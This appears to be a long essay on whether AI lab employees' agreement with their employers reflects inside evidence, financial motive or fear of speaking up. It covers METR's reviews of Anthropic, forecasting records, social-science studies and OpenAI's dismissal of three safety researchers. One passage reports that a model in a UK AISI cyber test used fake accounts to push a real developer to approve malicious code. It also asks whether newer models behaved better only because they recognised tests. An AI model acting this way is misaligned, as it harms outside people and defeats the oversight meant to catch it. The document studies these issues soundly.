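Outsiders who read a lab's internal documents have not been through its hiring process and do not depend on it for a salary. If their views move toward those of staff after reading the documents, information probably explains part of why staff agree with the lab.

METR's review of Anthropic's August risk report comes close to testing whether inside information changes minds. Anthropic had concluded that, as of July 2026, the risk of catastrophic harm from its models' misalignment was low. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked solely from the internal version of the report and described their review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, as relatively lightweight. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review but removed nothing, and METR changed none of its conclusions after hearing Anthropic's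 comments.

METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right about the level of risk, but METR's reasons were rather different. Anthropic argued that its models probably lacked strong hidden capabilities, that severe misalignment was unlikely to have escaped its checks, and that its safeguards would probably limit the damage if something went wrong. METR relied mainly on the models' limited capabilities, and much less on the safeguards or the alignment training. It called the risk report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

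The difference in reasons matters because safeguards might keep working as models improve, but an argument that relies on the models being weak becomes less convincing with every new model. METR's agreement about July's models therefore offers little reassurance about the unreleased models that Mills's sources described in November, which they said were far more powerful than anything the two companies had released.

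Inside information made METR more sceptical of Anthropic on one subject. The internal report contained examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version, and they led METR to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. This is probably the clearest effect of access in the review, because the reviewers could compare their own conclusions with those the public would reach. An employee who read the same examples would have had the same reason to lose confidence. Inside information should therefore bring outsiders closer to what well-informed staff privately think, which may not be what the company says.

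METR's overall agreement is harder to attribute to inside access, because it has accepted Anthropic's conclusion every time, whatever it was shown. For its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), METR had an unredacted draft and interviews with staff, and agreed that the risk was low, partly because the models' capabilities were limited. It also accepted the claim in Anthropic's February 2026 report that the risk of its models automating research and causing a catastrophe was very low. But METR (2026) added that it would probably have disagreed based on that report's evidence alone. It agreed because of evidence from outside Anthropic, namely its own tests of the model and the lack of public reports that the model had automated any key field of research.

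The inside evidence in that case was thin. According to METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, Anthropic based its judgement mainly on a survey of 16 of its own staff about what the model could do. METR criticised the sample size, the framing and the choice of answers, and found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". The company's position therefore rested largely on what staff thought, rather than on the decisive secret data that an outsider might imagine had persuaded them.

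In November METR published a much deeper review, for which Anthropic had shared a private version of the August report and extensive other internal data. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) again agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but METR also thought the models had plausibly crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research by then. The accompanying *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) said that much of the evidence METR could not publish had several plausible interpretations, and that Anthropic's own researchers were also very uncertain about how to put it together. So even people with nearly full access may have to rely on what they already believed.

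Sharing the record of an incident also failed to settle a disagreement between Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that had tested Claude Mythos 5. The institute had asked the model to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. In nine of 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the test and affected real people and organisations. In one case it used fake accounts to press a real developer to approve malicious code. Anthropic and the institute each investigated, and XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that both found Mythos 5 the most aggressive model tested. They disagreed about whether newer models had behaved better because training had improved or because the models could tell they were in a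 test. Anyone deciding whether to trust the newer models needs to know which it was.

Evidence from the labs sometimes persuades outsiders whose views were far from the labs' own. In April 2026, Anthropic revealed that its unreleased Mythos model could find and exploit security flaws that people had missed for nearly two decades. According to Axios, the disclosure prompted the Trump administration to act as a gatekeeper for new models. Officials had other reasons to want a say over AI, but they didn't work at Anthropic, so a wish to protect their jobs there can't explain their response.

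METR's staff are less distant from Anthropic. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to AI company employees, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some lab staff. Gyges argues that an accountant with comparable ties would probably have to withdraw from an audit. Gyges is mainly worried about oversight, but the ties also make it harder to tell whether inside information persuaded METR's researchers. If they resemble a lab's safety staff in background and outlook, they might agree with those staff before reading any internal documents. This objection is much weaker where METR criticised Anthropic, as it did over monitoring.

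InternetUA's *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот»* (2026) reports that six METR researchers now have company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk teams. Anthropic has also given up its veto over what METR publishes. It can still demand redactions in narrow categories, such as customer data and model architecture, but METR may say publicly whether it thinks they were justified.

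A stronger test would record what a more varied group of outsiders believed before they got access. Suppose 40 qualified people, half of whom think a lab's safety work is adequate, agree to take part. Twenty of them, chosen at random, spend a month with the lab's internal evidence, and the other twenty follow the news. Afterwards 70% of the first group think the work is adequate, compared with 55% of the second. Access has produced a shift of 15 points, and the other five would have happened anyway. At Birch, the invented lab where changed minds accounted for 31 points of agreement, a result like this would suggest that the evidence explains roughly half of them. (With only 20 people in each group the estimate would be very rough, so a real study would need many more.)

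No lab has run such an experiment. The practical obstacles look surmountable, since Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all took part in the pilot behind METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which assessed the risks from AI agents used inside the companies.

### Whose forecasts were more accurate?

People who can see the next model ought to be better at predicting what AI will soon be able to do. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026), Benjamin Todd, who co-founded the careers charity 80,000 Hours, tested something close to this by comparing forecasts with 18 months of actual progress. The general public underestimated progress most, along with superforecasters, who have the best record at predicting geopolitical events. AI experts underestimated it less, and company leaders were mostly a little too optimistic.

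Todd suggests expecting anything the leaders said would happen in six months to take six to 18. That makes their forecasts imprecise, but some outsiders were much further off. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 published AI researchers, the median forecast for when AI would solve a famous open problem in mathematics was about 2054. Less than two years later, Mills reports, an Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased version of Claude to solve one by proving the Riemann hypothesis. Todd also notes that superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion in annualised revenue by the end of 2026, and the two companies had reached $100 billion by July.

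Inside information would produce this, but so would optimism alone. A person who predicts rapid progress every year will look well informed in any year when progress is rapid. Company leaders are also raising money and recruiting, which gives them reasons to be optimistic in public, and they have some power to make their forecasts come true.

Comparing leaders with equally bullish outsiders would help to show whether the leaders forecast well because of inside information or because they were optimistic. One of the most accurate forecasts Todd examined was *AI 2027*, a scenario of very fast AI progress written by a group outside the labs, although its lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, had worked at OpenAI until 2024. Todd reports that events have moved 70–90% as quickly as in the scenario. Its revenue forecast was too low, with the largest AI company earning $38 billion a year by September 2026,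 when Anthropic was earning around $65 billion. If outsiders who read public trends aggressively can forecast about as well as the leaders, access to unreleased models may not have been the leaders' main advantage.

Some outsiders' forecasts were accurate too. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, checked survey forecasts for the end of 2025. The median forecast for FrontierMath, a set of very hard maths problems, was 40%, and the best score was 40.7%. The median forecasts were also fairly close on software engineering, somewhat low on computer use, and 20 percentage points too low on a cybersecurity test. Todd, who expects faster AI progress than most, had guessed that FrontierMath scores would reach only 32% by the end of 2026, but they reached 94% by September.

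Compared with ordinary staff, leaders also see more of the company's plans, talk more to investors and have more to gain from public confidence. Todd's comparison doesn't show whether an engineer at Google DeepMind forecasts better than an equally able engineer elsewhere.

A good record of forecasting AI progress also doesn't imply good judgement about safety. Benchmark forecasts can be clearly checked within a year or two, so forecasters can learn from their mistakes. Nobody gets that kind of feedback on whether a safeguard would stop a catastrophe. Anthropic's leaders could have predicted every benchmark score correctly and still not have known about the eleven-month gap in their own safeguards. If anything, Todd's results give outsiders a reason to take lab leaders seriously when they say powerful models are coming soon, but little reason to believe them when they say they can control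 those models.

### Can outsiders check an appeal to secret evidence?

An employee who tells a critic "you would agree if you had seen what I've seen" may well be right. But the critic cannot distinguish this employee from one who misread the same evidence or one who saw nothing much. Trusting every such claim would also reward the most secretive labs, because their staff could appeal to more unpublished evidence.

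Independent evaluators only partly solve this, because the public then has to trust the evaluators. In METR's November assessment of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to protect information that could help rival developers. METR did publish a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, so readers can at least see how much of the conclusion rests on material they can't inspect.

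Claims about future progress are the easiest to check. An employee could write down what they expect outsiders to learn over the next year and publish a cryptographic fingerprint of the text, a short code that hides the contents but would no longer match if anyone changed a word. A year later the employee would publish the text, and anyone could compare its accuracy with that of forecasts outsiders had made on the same day. Employees would have to register every prediction in advance, because otherwise they could reveal only the ones that came true.

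For claims about safety, a lab could often publish a result without the details behind it. Suppose staff are reassured by the lab's monitoring of its AI agents. Evaluators could plant 200 examples of forbidden behaviour in the agents' logs, without warning the monitoring team, and publish how many the monitors caught. Rivals couldn't use that number to train a better model. Catching 190 would support the staff's confidence, and catching only 90 would undermine it.

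Claims about how a company makes decisions need a different kind of record. Some people who spoke to Mills fear that executives will choose profits over safety, while Anthropic says it may hold back even when doing so is costly. Before training a model, a lab could write down which test results would stop its release and give the document to an evaluator. After the release decision, the evaluator would report whether the lab had kept to those conditions or changed them.

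## Can a job change sincere beliefs without new evidence?

At Birch, the second of the three invented labs, 31 points of the agreement come from people who changed their minds after joining. Suppose Maya and Tom are two of them. Maya doubted the company's safety plan until she spent a month trying to get around its safeguards and mostly failed. Tom had the same doubts. Over the same year, he moved into a job presenting the plan to customers, made most of his friends at work and took out a mortgage that he hopes to pay off with his shares. At some point he started to find the plan convincing. Both would sincerely say in an anonymous survey that they agree with the company.

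Most people would call both of them persuaded, but only Maya was persuaded by evidence, because she would still have doubts if the safeguards had failed. Tom's new view is motivated belief. He would still have doubts if he had spent the year in a different job, and he might well have come round to a much worse plan if he had been presenting that one instead. The plan may be good either way, but Tom's agreement gives an outsider no reason to think so, whereas Maya's does.

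Anonymity wouldn't help with Tom, because he isn't hiding an opinion. Asking him for his reasons wouldn't help much, since he probably knows the case for the plan better than Maya does. Comparing staff who have different jobs or shareholdings isn't enough either, because people partly choose both. Ideally, a researcher would assign jobs and shares at random. Labs are unlikely to allow that, but two experiments elsewhere come close, and a third study uses the deaths and retirements of chief executives in a similar way.

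### Arguing for one side

For *Self-Persuasion* (2021), Schwardmann, Tripodi and van der Weele surveyed 473 people at four international debating competitions. In each round, the organisers randomly assigned teams to argue for or against a motion, such as one regretting the EU's introduction of freedom of movement. Debaters had 15 minutes to prepare and could not research the topic. Just before speaking, they estimated the probability that certain factual claims helpful to one side were true. They also estimated the chance that teams arguing for the motion would win most of the other debates in that round. More accurate answers gave them a better chance of a cash prize.

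Before they knew their sides, the two groups of debaters held the same factual beliefs on average. After 15 minutes of preparation, debaters arguing for a motion thought the facts that helped it were about 7 percentage points more likely to be true than their opponents did. They were also about 6 points more confident that their side would win in other debates. The beliefs of adjudicators, who had no side to defend, fell in between, so the average debater had moved by roughly half the gap.

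The gaps changed little after debaters listened to the other side for an hour. They were then about 5 and 8 points, and neither change was statistically significant. The next day, the gap in factual beliefs was still about 80% of what it had been straight after the debate. Raising the prize from €5 to €50 had no clear effect, which suggests that debaters believed their answers rather than just staying in character.

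The effect on factual beliefs was about half as large among more experienced debaters, but the effect on confidence was no smaller. Schwardmann and colleagues asked adjudicators to predict the gaps, and the adjudicators overestimated the gap in factual beliefs by about a third and were nearly right about confidence. So the debating community was subject to this bias even though it knew about it.

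Many lab staff have to argue for one side, including recruiters, policy staff, people who write safety reports, and anyone who has to explain to relatives why they work there. They can defend the same company for years, whereas a debater defends a position for an hour and may argue the opposite side in the next round. Self-persuasion could therefore be much stronger among lab staff, but the study followed debaters only until the next day, so it can't show whether the effect builds up.

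The effect could also be smaller at labs. A guess about an obscure statistic is probably easier to shift than an opinion about extinction that someone has held for a decade. Staff also chose their employer, so many of them already held similar views when they joined. The debaters' donations to charities connected with the motion barely changed before the debate. The average effect across the three measures was about a fifth of the average in comparable laboratory experiments.

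Part of the shift came from the arguments debaters thought of. On average, they came up with almost one more argument for their own side than for the other. The researchers estimated that this imbalance explained 14% of the effect on factual beliefs and 44% of the effect on confidence. Tom may have changed his mind similarly. Every argument that convinced him could be a good one, but he looked for them because his job required it.

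### Owning shares

About six weeks before Israel's 2015 election, Jha and Shayo (2018), in *Valuing Peace*, randomly assigned 1,036 of 1,345 Jewish Israeli voters to be offered financial assets worth about $50 or $100. The other 309 got nothing. Most of the assets tracked Israeli or Palestinian shares, and the owners could trade a tenth of their holdings each week. Participants answered questions about politics in separate surveys. At the end, the researchers asked them what the study could teach, and only one mentioned the elections.

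Among those offered assets, 31% voted for parties that wanted to restart peace talks, compared with 25% of the control group. Parties sceptical of talks got 31% of the vote among those offered assets and 36% in the control group.

Jha and Shayo concluded that owning shares had made people reassess the risks of the conflict. Self-interest could also explain the change in votes, because moves towards peace tend to raise share prices. But about a third of the people offered assets had to cash out just before the election, and their votes shifted at least as much as those of people who still had money at stake. An offer of $100 in assets also did not have a significantly larger effect than an offer of $50. The owners became more likely to know how the stock market had performed, and they read more financial news. They also expected a peace agreement to do more for Israel's economy, though not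 for their own finances. The effect on voting intentions was still there a year later.

This complicates the distinction between motive and evidence. The shares seem to have changed what people paid attention to, and what they learned may well have been true. Equity could do the same to a lab employee, who might follow the company's revenue closely, read what investors write and learn a great deal about how useful customers find the product, but much less about how it could help somebody make a biological weapon. Such a person could become more favourable to the company without believing anything false or thinking about their own finances.

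But the sums are very different. A direct financial motive that had no visible effect at $100 could have a large one at $5 million, and Jha and Shayo say that a larger intervention might create one. Their participants also received the assets by lottery, while people may join a lab partly for the equity. And the assets tracked stock indices, banks and telephone companies, which depend on the whole economy, whereas shares in a single lab give people a reason to care whether that lab beats its rivals.

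### Following the boss

American law requires candidates for federal office to report the employer of anyone who gives them more than $200. *Do CEOs Affect Employees' Political Choices?* (Babenko, Fedaseyeu and Zhang, 2017) uses these records to compare the donations of chief executives and their employees at large American companies between 1999 and 2014. Employees gave about three times as much to candidates their chief executive supported as to other candidates.

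Employees might share their chief executive's interests, or have joined the company because they shared its politics. To test this, the researchers examined 1,023 changes of chief executive. Only 16% of the candidates the new chief executive supported had also received money from the old one. After the change, employees gave about $1,300 more to each candidate the new chief executive supported and about $400 less to each candidate the old one had supported. Their donations should not have changed much if they had just been following their own interests.

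A company might replace its chief executive because its business or its politics had already changed. Babenko and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis with 302 cases in which the outgoing chief executive had died or was at least 65, and found a similar pattern. They also looked only at employees who had donated both before and after the change, and concluded that about a third of the shift came from changes in who was donating and the rest from the same people donating differently.

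Employees can change their donations without changing their beliefs, because donations of this size are public, so employers can see them. The study could not determine whether employees were coerced. Before the 2012 election, the chief executive of Murray Energy, a coal company, held fundraisers for two presidential candidates. Of the money his employees gave them, 95.5% arrived within a week of his appeals, which looks more like people responding to a request than changing their convictions.

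Another result fits sincere influence better. Where the previous chief executive had not donated, about 70% of the new one's effect came from employees who had previously given to candidates from more than one party. Employees who had given only to the opposing party did not follow. If fear had been the main cause, opponents would have had at least as much reason to switch. But disagreeing may have had consequences. In a summary of the version published in 2020, Fedaseyeu, Babenko and Zhang report that employees whose donations did not match the chief executive's were more likely to leave, though they could not tell resignations from dismissals.

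At a lab, the staff most likely to follow a leader would therefore be those without firm views. That could be a large group if most staff see their work as just a job, as leogao has argued about OpenAI. The study would be hard to repeat at a lab, because labs rarely change chief executive and Anthropic never has. Studying staff after a leader changes his mind would be less informative, because they can usually see what changed it. When Sam Altman began talking about pacing AI development, his employees also knew about the security breach that had alarmed him. Anyone who became more cautious that summer could have been following Altman or reacting to the breach.

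Colleagues may influence people as much as bosses do. Hudson (2025), in *Selection or Socialization*, studied executives at 823 American companies over 21 years and concluded that their politics changed mainly through one another's personal influence, rather than through anyone's formal power. The study by Fos, Kempf and Tsoutsoura pointed to executives leaving instead, so it is still unclear how much each explanation matters.

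### Pressures on safety researchers

None of these studies took place at an AI lab, but leogao, writing from inside one, has said that working at a lab severely distorts how safety researchers think, and gave examples when asked. According to leogao, researchers have an incentive to choose work that also makes models more capable or that can go into a product. They also have an incentive not to think too hard about how a method that works on today's models might fail on much stronger ones. And they come to think it is good for their company to move faster and win, an effect leogao considers especially bad at Anthropic.

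The rest of the list has less to do with money or loyalty. leogao thinks lab researchers trust what they can see much more than abstract arguments. They overrate what people inside labs know and dismiss work done elsewhere. They also tend not to attempt anything ambitious, because a tiny improvement to something enormous is easy to justify.

In the same discussion, someone quoted Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers, on how access to secrets affects officials. Ellsberg said officials stop learning from people without a clearance, because they keep wondering what those people would say if they knew the secrets. He thought it took two or three years to discover how limited and unreliable secret information can be. Someone replied that this matched their own experience, and that the vast majority of lab employees have been there for less time than that. If Ellsberg is right, inside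 information can make people worse at weighing everything else they hear, even when the information is good.

Another participant suggested that staff describe a newly released model as very well aligned because they compare it with worse models that the company has not released. This explanation requires no financial motive. Staff who have seen ten badly behaved models may sincerely call the eleventh safe, but an outsider learns only that it is better than the other ten, not whether it is safe enough to use.

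As evidence of distortion, leogao says that the typical lab employee often underestimates both how fast AI will progress and how alarming its alignment failures will be. Underestimating progress is weak evidence for a claim about labs, because outsiders have mostly underestimated it too, many of them by more than company leaders did. It is also unclear why owning shares in an AI company would make anyone expect slow progress. Employees who want to feel comfortable about their jobs would be expected to underestimate alignment failures, but leogao gave no figures showing that they do.

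leogao also thinks outsiders have biases, roughly opposite to those of lab staff. The forums where many critics gather could do with slightly more trust in what people can observe, and some members repeat ideas without really understanding them. leogao's advice is to spend time in both places and try to correct for both, although leogao considers the forums much closer to sane. One critic objected that anybody can look balanced by choosing which two camps to stand between. The critic's own guess was that labs distort thinking more than the outside world does. But lab staff could make a similar accusation against the forums, as the critic admitted, and each side would then just be restating what it already believed.

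### Separating motive from evidence

Precautions like the ones Carlsmith took may help an individual recruit, but outsiders need tests that do not depend on how well people understand their own beliefs. For example, a researcher could survey people on the same team, who have access to the same evidence in internal reports, and check whether those with more equity, and so more to lose, are more confident that the company is doing good.

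A defender of the lab could reply that people with more equity usually joined earlier and may have been more convinced from the start. This is a serious problem for a simple comparison of staff with large and small stakes. Suppose 100 people joined a lab in 2021, when 80% of recruits agreed with it, and another 100 joined in 2025, when 50% did. Nobody has changed their mind since. Suppose also that 80 of the first group and 20 of the second have large stakes, and that within each group, agreement doesn't depend on the size of the stake. Then 74% of the people with large stakes agree with the lab, compared with 56% of those with small ones, an 18-point gap that equity did not cause.

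Comparing people who joined at about the same time but, by luck, hold very different amounts of equity removes most of this problem. Suppose each recruit gets $300,000 in shares at the latest price, and a funding round then triples that price. Someone who joined a month before the round now holds $900,000, three times as much as someone who joined a month after it. They chose much the same company and have seen much the same evidence since. If 70% of the earlier recruits agree with the company a year later and only 60% of the later ones do, the extra money is a likely cause.

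Some recruits might have heard about the round and hurried to join before it, and they may differ from the others in other ways too. With 200 people in each group, chance could easily produce a gap of up to nine points, so a researcher would probably have to combine several funding rounds. Wealth can also have the opposite effect, because a person with $900,000 can better afford to lose the job and may find it easier to entertain doubts, so the comparison would measure only the net effect.

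Roles are easier to assign at random than shares. A lab could give 200 employees the same file of test results for a new model, then choose half by lottery to write the case for releasing it and have the rest write the case against. Everyone would then privately estimate the chance of a serious incident within six months. A difference of six percentage points between the two groups' estimates would be the effect of the role alone. If product and safety staff who had read the same file differed by 25 points, that would suggest something else also divides them, such as whom each team hires or the effects of years in a role.

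Outside researchers with the same access, such as those at METR, could serve as another comparison group, but the labs may influence them too. One forum commenter estimates that more than half of the talent in AI safety works at frontier labs, and suspects that those labs' incentives strongly influence how hard the whole field thinks alignment is. If so, insiders and outsiders may share some motivated beliefs, and comparing them would understate the effect of motive.

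Another test is whether people's views change when they sell their equity. Private companies sometimes hold tender offers, in which staff can sell some of their shares. A researcher could survey staff a month before the sale and again six months after. But people who have lost faith in a company are probably keener to sell, so comparing sellers with everyone else would be misleading. If the company let only people with two years' service take part, it would be better to compare everyone who had just reached two years with everyone who had just missed it, whether or not they sold.

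If employees allowed to sell became noticeably more critical than those who were not, and both groups had seen the same things, that would be good evidence of motivated belief. If nothing changed, the result would be harder to interpret. The Israeli voters who had cashed out still voted differently, and people who sell their shares still remember what they learned while they owned them. Most sellers would also still have their salary, their friends at work and perhaps more shares to come. Even an employee who has promised their shares to charity has a reason to want the price to rise, and may find it easier to believe in the company because the money would do so much good.

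## How much disagreement goes unspoken, and what holds it back?

At Cedar, the third invented lab, 40% of staff privately disagree with the company but only 10% appear to. If Cedar employs 1,000 people, 300 of them disagree without saying so publicly. Suppose 50 of the 300 can't explain their doubts without revealing confidential test results, which they think they should protect. Another 80 argue with their managers every week and expect that to achieve more than a public statement would. A further 70 think nothing they say will make any difference. The other 100 expect to lose something if they criticize the company, such as a promotion or a good reference. Only this last group's silence counts as chilling, so chilling explains 10 of the 30 percentage points of withheld disagreement at Cedar.

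Nobody has measured this split at a real lab. The 300 also exclude staff who are silent because they have no opinion.

Worried staff can have good reasons to avoid publicity. In September 2026 the news site *The Information* published a leak suggesting that OpenAI's latest Astra model might be harder to monitor. Three safety employees whom OpenAI dismissed a month later denied being the source. Korbak, Wang and Balesni wrote in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own* that the article had undermined their efforts to get several companies to limit the development of models that nobody can monitor.

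It can be hard to separate this kind of judgement from fear. An employee might choose a memo over a post on X because they think it will be more persuasive to the chief executive, or because they expect the chief executive to stop reading their memos if they post. The first reason is judgement and the second is fear of a penalty, but many people probably have both. Asking employees what they would do if nobody could hold the post against them would help separate the two.

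People who say nothing in public may still speak up at work. Korbak and his co-authors say that until their dismissal, staff at OpenAI could raise safety concerns and disagree openly. At such a company, outsiders may overestimate how much staff agree, while managers have a more accurate picture. If staff are silent with colleagues too, managers make decisions without hearing the objections, and each doubter may conclude that nobody else has doubts.

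### How often do employees keep quiet at work?

Silence towards managers is common in ordinary workplaces. For *An Exploratory Study of Employee Silence* (2003), Milliken, Morrison and Hewlin interviewed 40 full-time employees in fields such as consulting, finance and advertising. Thirty-four (85%) said they had at least once felt unable to raise an issue with their bosses that they thought was important. About half (51%) generally felt comfortable speaking up, 23% did not, and 27% could speak only to certain people or about certain subjects.

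The 85% includes anyone who had kept back even one concern, however many others they had raised, and the interviewees had been in their jobs for four years on average, so the figure doesn't show that they were often silent. They were also part-time business students who had volunteered for a study about speaking up at work, so they may have had more to say on the subject than most people.

Interviewees most often avoided discussing the performance or competence of a colleague or boss, a subject 37.5% said they avoided, while 35% avoided raising problems with how the organisation worked or ideas for improving it. Most of those who could speak about only some subjects were comfortable discussing specific tasks but not the organisation in general. At a lab, the equivalent might be an engineer who reports a bug in a safety test but never asks whether the company should be training the model.

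The most common reason for silence was fear of getting a bad reputation and so damaging relationships. The third most common, according to NYU Stern's *Research in the News*, was the belief that speaking up would make no difference. A lab could therefore keep a promise never to fire critics and still hear little criticism from staff who want their colleagues to like them.

Superiors' power over staff explains only part of this silence. In an article for the World Economic Forum (2022), a researcher who has surveyed workers online since 2018 reports that they confront superiors about illegal, unethical or hurtful behaviour roughly a third of the time, and colleagues with no power over them about as often. Even if a lab never punished dissent, many of its staff who disagreed would probably still not say so.

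### Contracts and shares

In 2024 the public learned that OpenAI had been asking departing staff to sign agreements never to criticise the company. People who refused risked losing equity they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, later the lead author of *AI 2027*, was one of those who refused. AIWI reports that he put about $2 million at risk, or 85% of his family's net worth. It also cites a claim from a forum post that the agreements had bound more than 500 former employees for life.

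Agreements like these are especially damaging for outsiders who want to know what staff think, because former employees are among the few people who can say whether current staff are keeping disagreements to themselves. They know the company from the inside and no longer need a promotion from it.

OpenAI has since changed its terms. It told the Future of Life Institute in 2025 that it had no non-disparagement clauses, except in mutual agreements with current or former employees. Its confidentiality clauses could still restrict some public disclosures, but not reports to the company or to regulators. An employee can therefore post that OpenAI is reckless but may not be able to publish the test result that convinced them. The restriction protects genuine secrets, but it also makes staff criticism sound vaguer than it is.

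Other companies have used contracts against critics. Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* reports that Meta enforced an arbitration clause to stop Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former director of public policy at Facebook, from promoting her book about the company.

Shares can discourage criticism without any special clause. Most OpenAI staff work "at will", so the company can generally dismiss them without giving a reason, and Transformer points out that dismissal could cost them lucrative future payouts. An employee with $3 million in shares still to vest might think a critical post would raise the chance of dismissal by two percentage points. The post would then have an expected cost of up to $60,000, and it would probably change nothing.

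### Publishing research and talking to reporters

Labs can also decide which of their employees' findings to publish. In December 2025 *WIRED* reported that OpenAI had become "more guarded" about publishing research on the economic harm AI might do, such as replacing jobs. At least two employees reportedly quit over this, including the data scientist Tom Cunningham, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Accused of Self-Censoring Research That Paints AI In a Bad Light*. AIWI's *Anonymous Sources* summarises Cunningham's parting message as a warning that the economic research team faced a tension between rigorous work and acting as the company's de facto advocacy arm.

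OpenAI told *WIRED* that the team's analysis was rigorous and covered possible disruption as well as benefits. Its chief strategy officer wrote to staff that the company should not avoid hard subjects, but that it was also responsible for building solutions because it had put AI into the world.

Outsiders haven't seen the unpublished drafts, so they can't tell whether the research OpenAI held back was sound or weak. But publication review can easily make staff look more optimistic than they are. Suppose a team writes five studies with encouraging results and five with worrying ones, and the company publishes all the encouraging studies but only one of the worrying ones. The team will look mostly optimistic to readers, although no researcher has changed their mind or said anything untrue.

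Review can also frustrate staff without favouring one side. Miles Brundage, formerly OpenAI's head of policy research, left in 2024 because the publishing constraints had "become too much". He said OpenAI had become so prominent that it reviewed its output from many angles. That sounds more like ordinary corporate caution than an attempt to suppress a particular view.

Staff who bypass the approval process and talk to reporters risk discovery. AIWI describes a report, based on a single anonymous source, that OpenAI's security team built a version of ChatGPT with access to internal messages, emails and documents. The team reportedly fed it news articles, and it identified the employees who had had access to the leaked information. OpenAI has secrets to protect from rivals, but employees who want to tell a reporter about a safety problem also have reason to fear the tool.

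### Reputation and access

People who work on AI safety often move within a small group of organisations. Before joining OpenAI, Korbak worked at Anthropic, Wang led a team at the UK AI Security Institute, and Balesni was a founding member of Apollo Research, which studies misaligned AI. A person's next manager may well know their last one, so a reputation for being difficult could hurt their career.

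Speaking up can damage a career in other industries. Lukasz Krupski reported safety concerns at Tesla, then won two legal cases and about £10,000 in compensation, but AIWI says he is still unemployed. At AI labs, competition for talent may offer some protection, because a researcher whom one lab considers a troublemaker may appeal to a rival. Dissent can even make a researcher more attractive to some employers. Cunningham, for example, went to work for METR.

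Some staff may worry more about losing influence than about losing money. Milliken and her co-authors argue that people who speak up can damage the relationships they need to get things done. A safety researcher whose manager stops inviting them to meetings about releases keeps their salary but loses a chance to influence those releases, which may be the main reason they took the job. If many researchers join labs to make them safer, the ones who care most about safety could also be the most careful about criticising their employer in public.

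### Three dismissals at OpenAI

OpenAI confirmed on 1 October 2026 that it had parted ways with Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, the three people who wrote the open letter. A spokesperson told CBS News that they had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures" (*OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information*, 2026).

All three had recently posted about the dangers of AI. Korbak wrote on 11 September that he was quite unhappy with much of what OpenAI did and very happy that he was allowed to say so, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI says three employees fired for mishandling ‘sensitive’ info* (2026). Korbak and Balesni had also worked on the investigation of the Hugging Face breach, for which OpenAI gave METR access to internal records.

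Korbak, who was METR's technical contact, said OpenAI dismissed him for the way he communicated with METR (Forlini, *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, 2026). He said the company told him this verbally and gave no details. Balesni said the company told him in his exit call that he had talked too much to outside safety organisations (NPR, *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*, 2026).

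Wang said the company's reason was that she had accessed an executive's email. According to the letter, OpenAI had given her that access for recruiting and failed to remove it when she asked. The letter says she later opened a sensitive email by accident and told the executive within minutes. It also denies that Korbak or Balesni went beyond their jobs, and says OpenAI was still working out its policies for the Hugging Face investigation while the investigation was under way.

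OpenAI disputes their version of events. It said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). The company told NPR that the three had violated its policies more than once, and that the problem went beyond their work with an outside evaluator. In an internal memo that OpenAI shared with NPR, a research leader wrote, "We do not terminate employees for raising concerns", and said the company strongly agreed with the letter's recommendations, which included keeping outside evaluators.

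The public evidence doesn't show who is right. OpenAI had tolerated open criticism from all three for weeks, which fits its claim that criticism was not the reason. But it has not published details of the violations, and Korbak says talking to METR was his job.

### Why a justified dismissal can still deter people

Most colleagues of the three employees can't see all the evidence either. Suppose an employee thinks there is a 10% chance that OpenAI punishes critics while giving other reasons. Three outspoken critics then lose their jobs in the same week, which the employee considers five times as likely at a company that punishes critics as at one that doesn't. The employee should now put the chance at about 36%, a sensible response to limited information even if all three dismissals were justified.

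Staff who believe OpenAI completely may also become more cautious. If they know that colleagues lost their jobs over how they handled information, but not exactly what those colleagues did wrong, the safest course is to say less to outsiders about everything. The three dismissed employees therefore asked OpenAI to set out clearly how staff may work with outside safety organisations. Most people occasionally break a minor rule, so staff who think critics attract closer scrutiny may keep quiet, even at a company that dismisses people only for real violations.

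A full public explanation would help, but employers often have privacy or legal reasons for not giving one. The letter's writers claim that their former colleagues are already afraid to speak. They are hardly neutral, but they probably still hear from people inside. The dismissals don't seem to have ended all contact with reporters. Mills's article about alarmed employees at OpenAI and Anthropic appeared in late November, though it named none of its sources.

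### Staff who can afford to speak

Many lab staff criticise their employers openly. Curi (2026), in *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion*, attributes this largely to the scarcity of the specialised researchers labs need to build better models. Last year, competition for the most sought-after ones pushed pay packages into the hundreds of millions of dollars. The labs also have largely permissive policies about what researchers may post on X.

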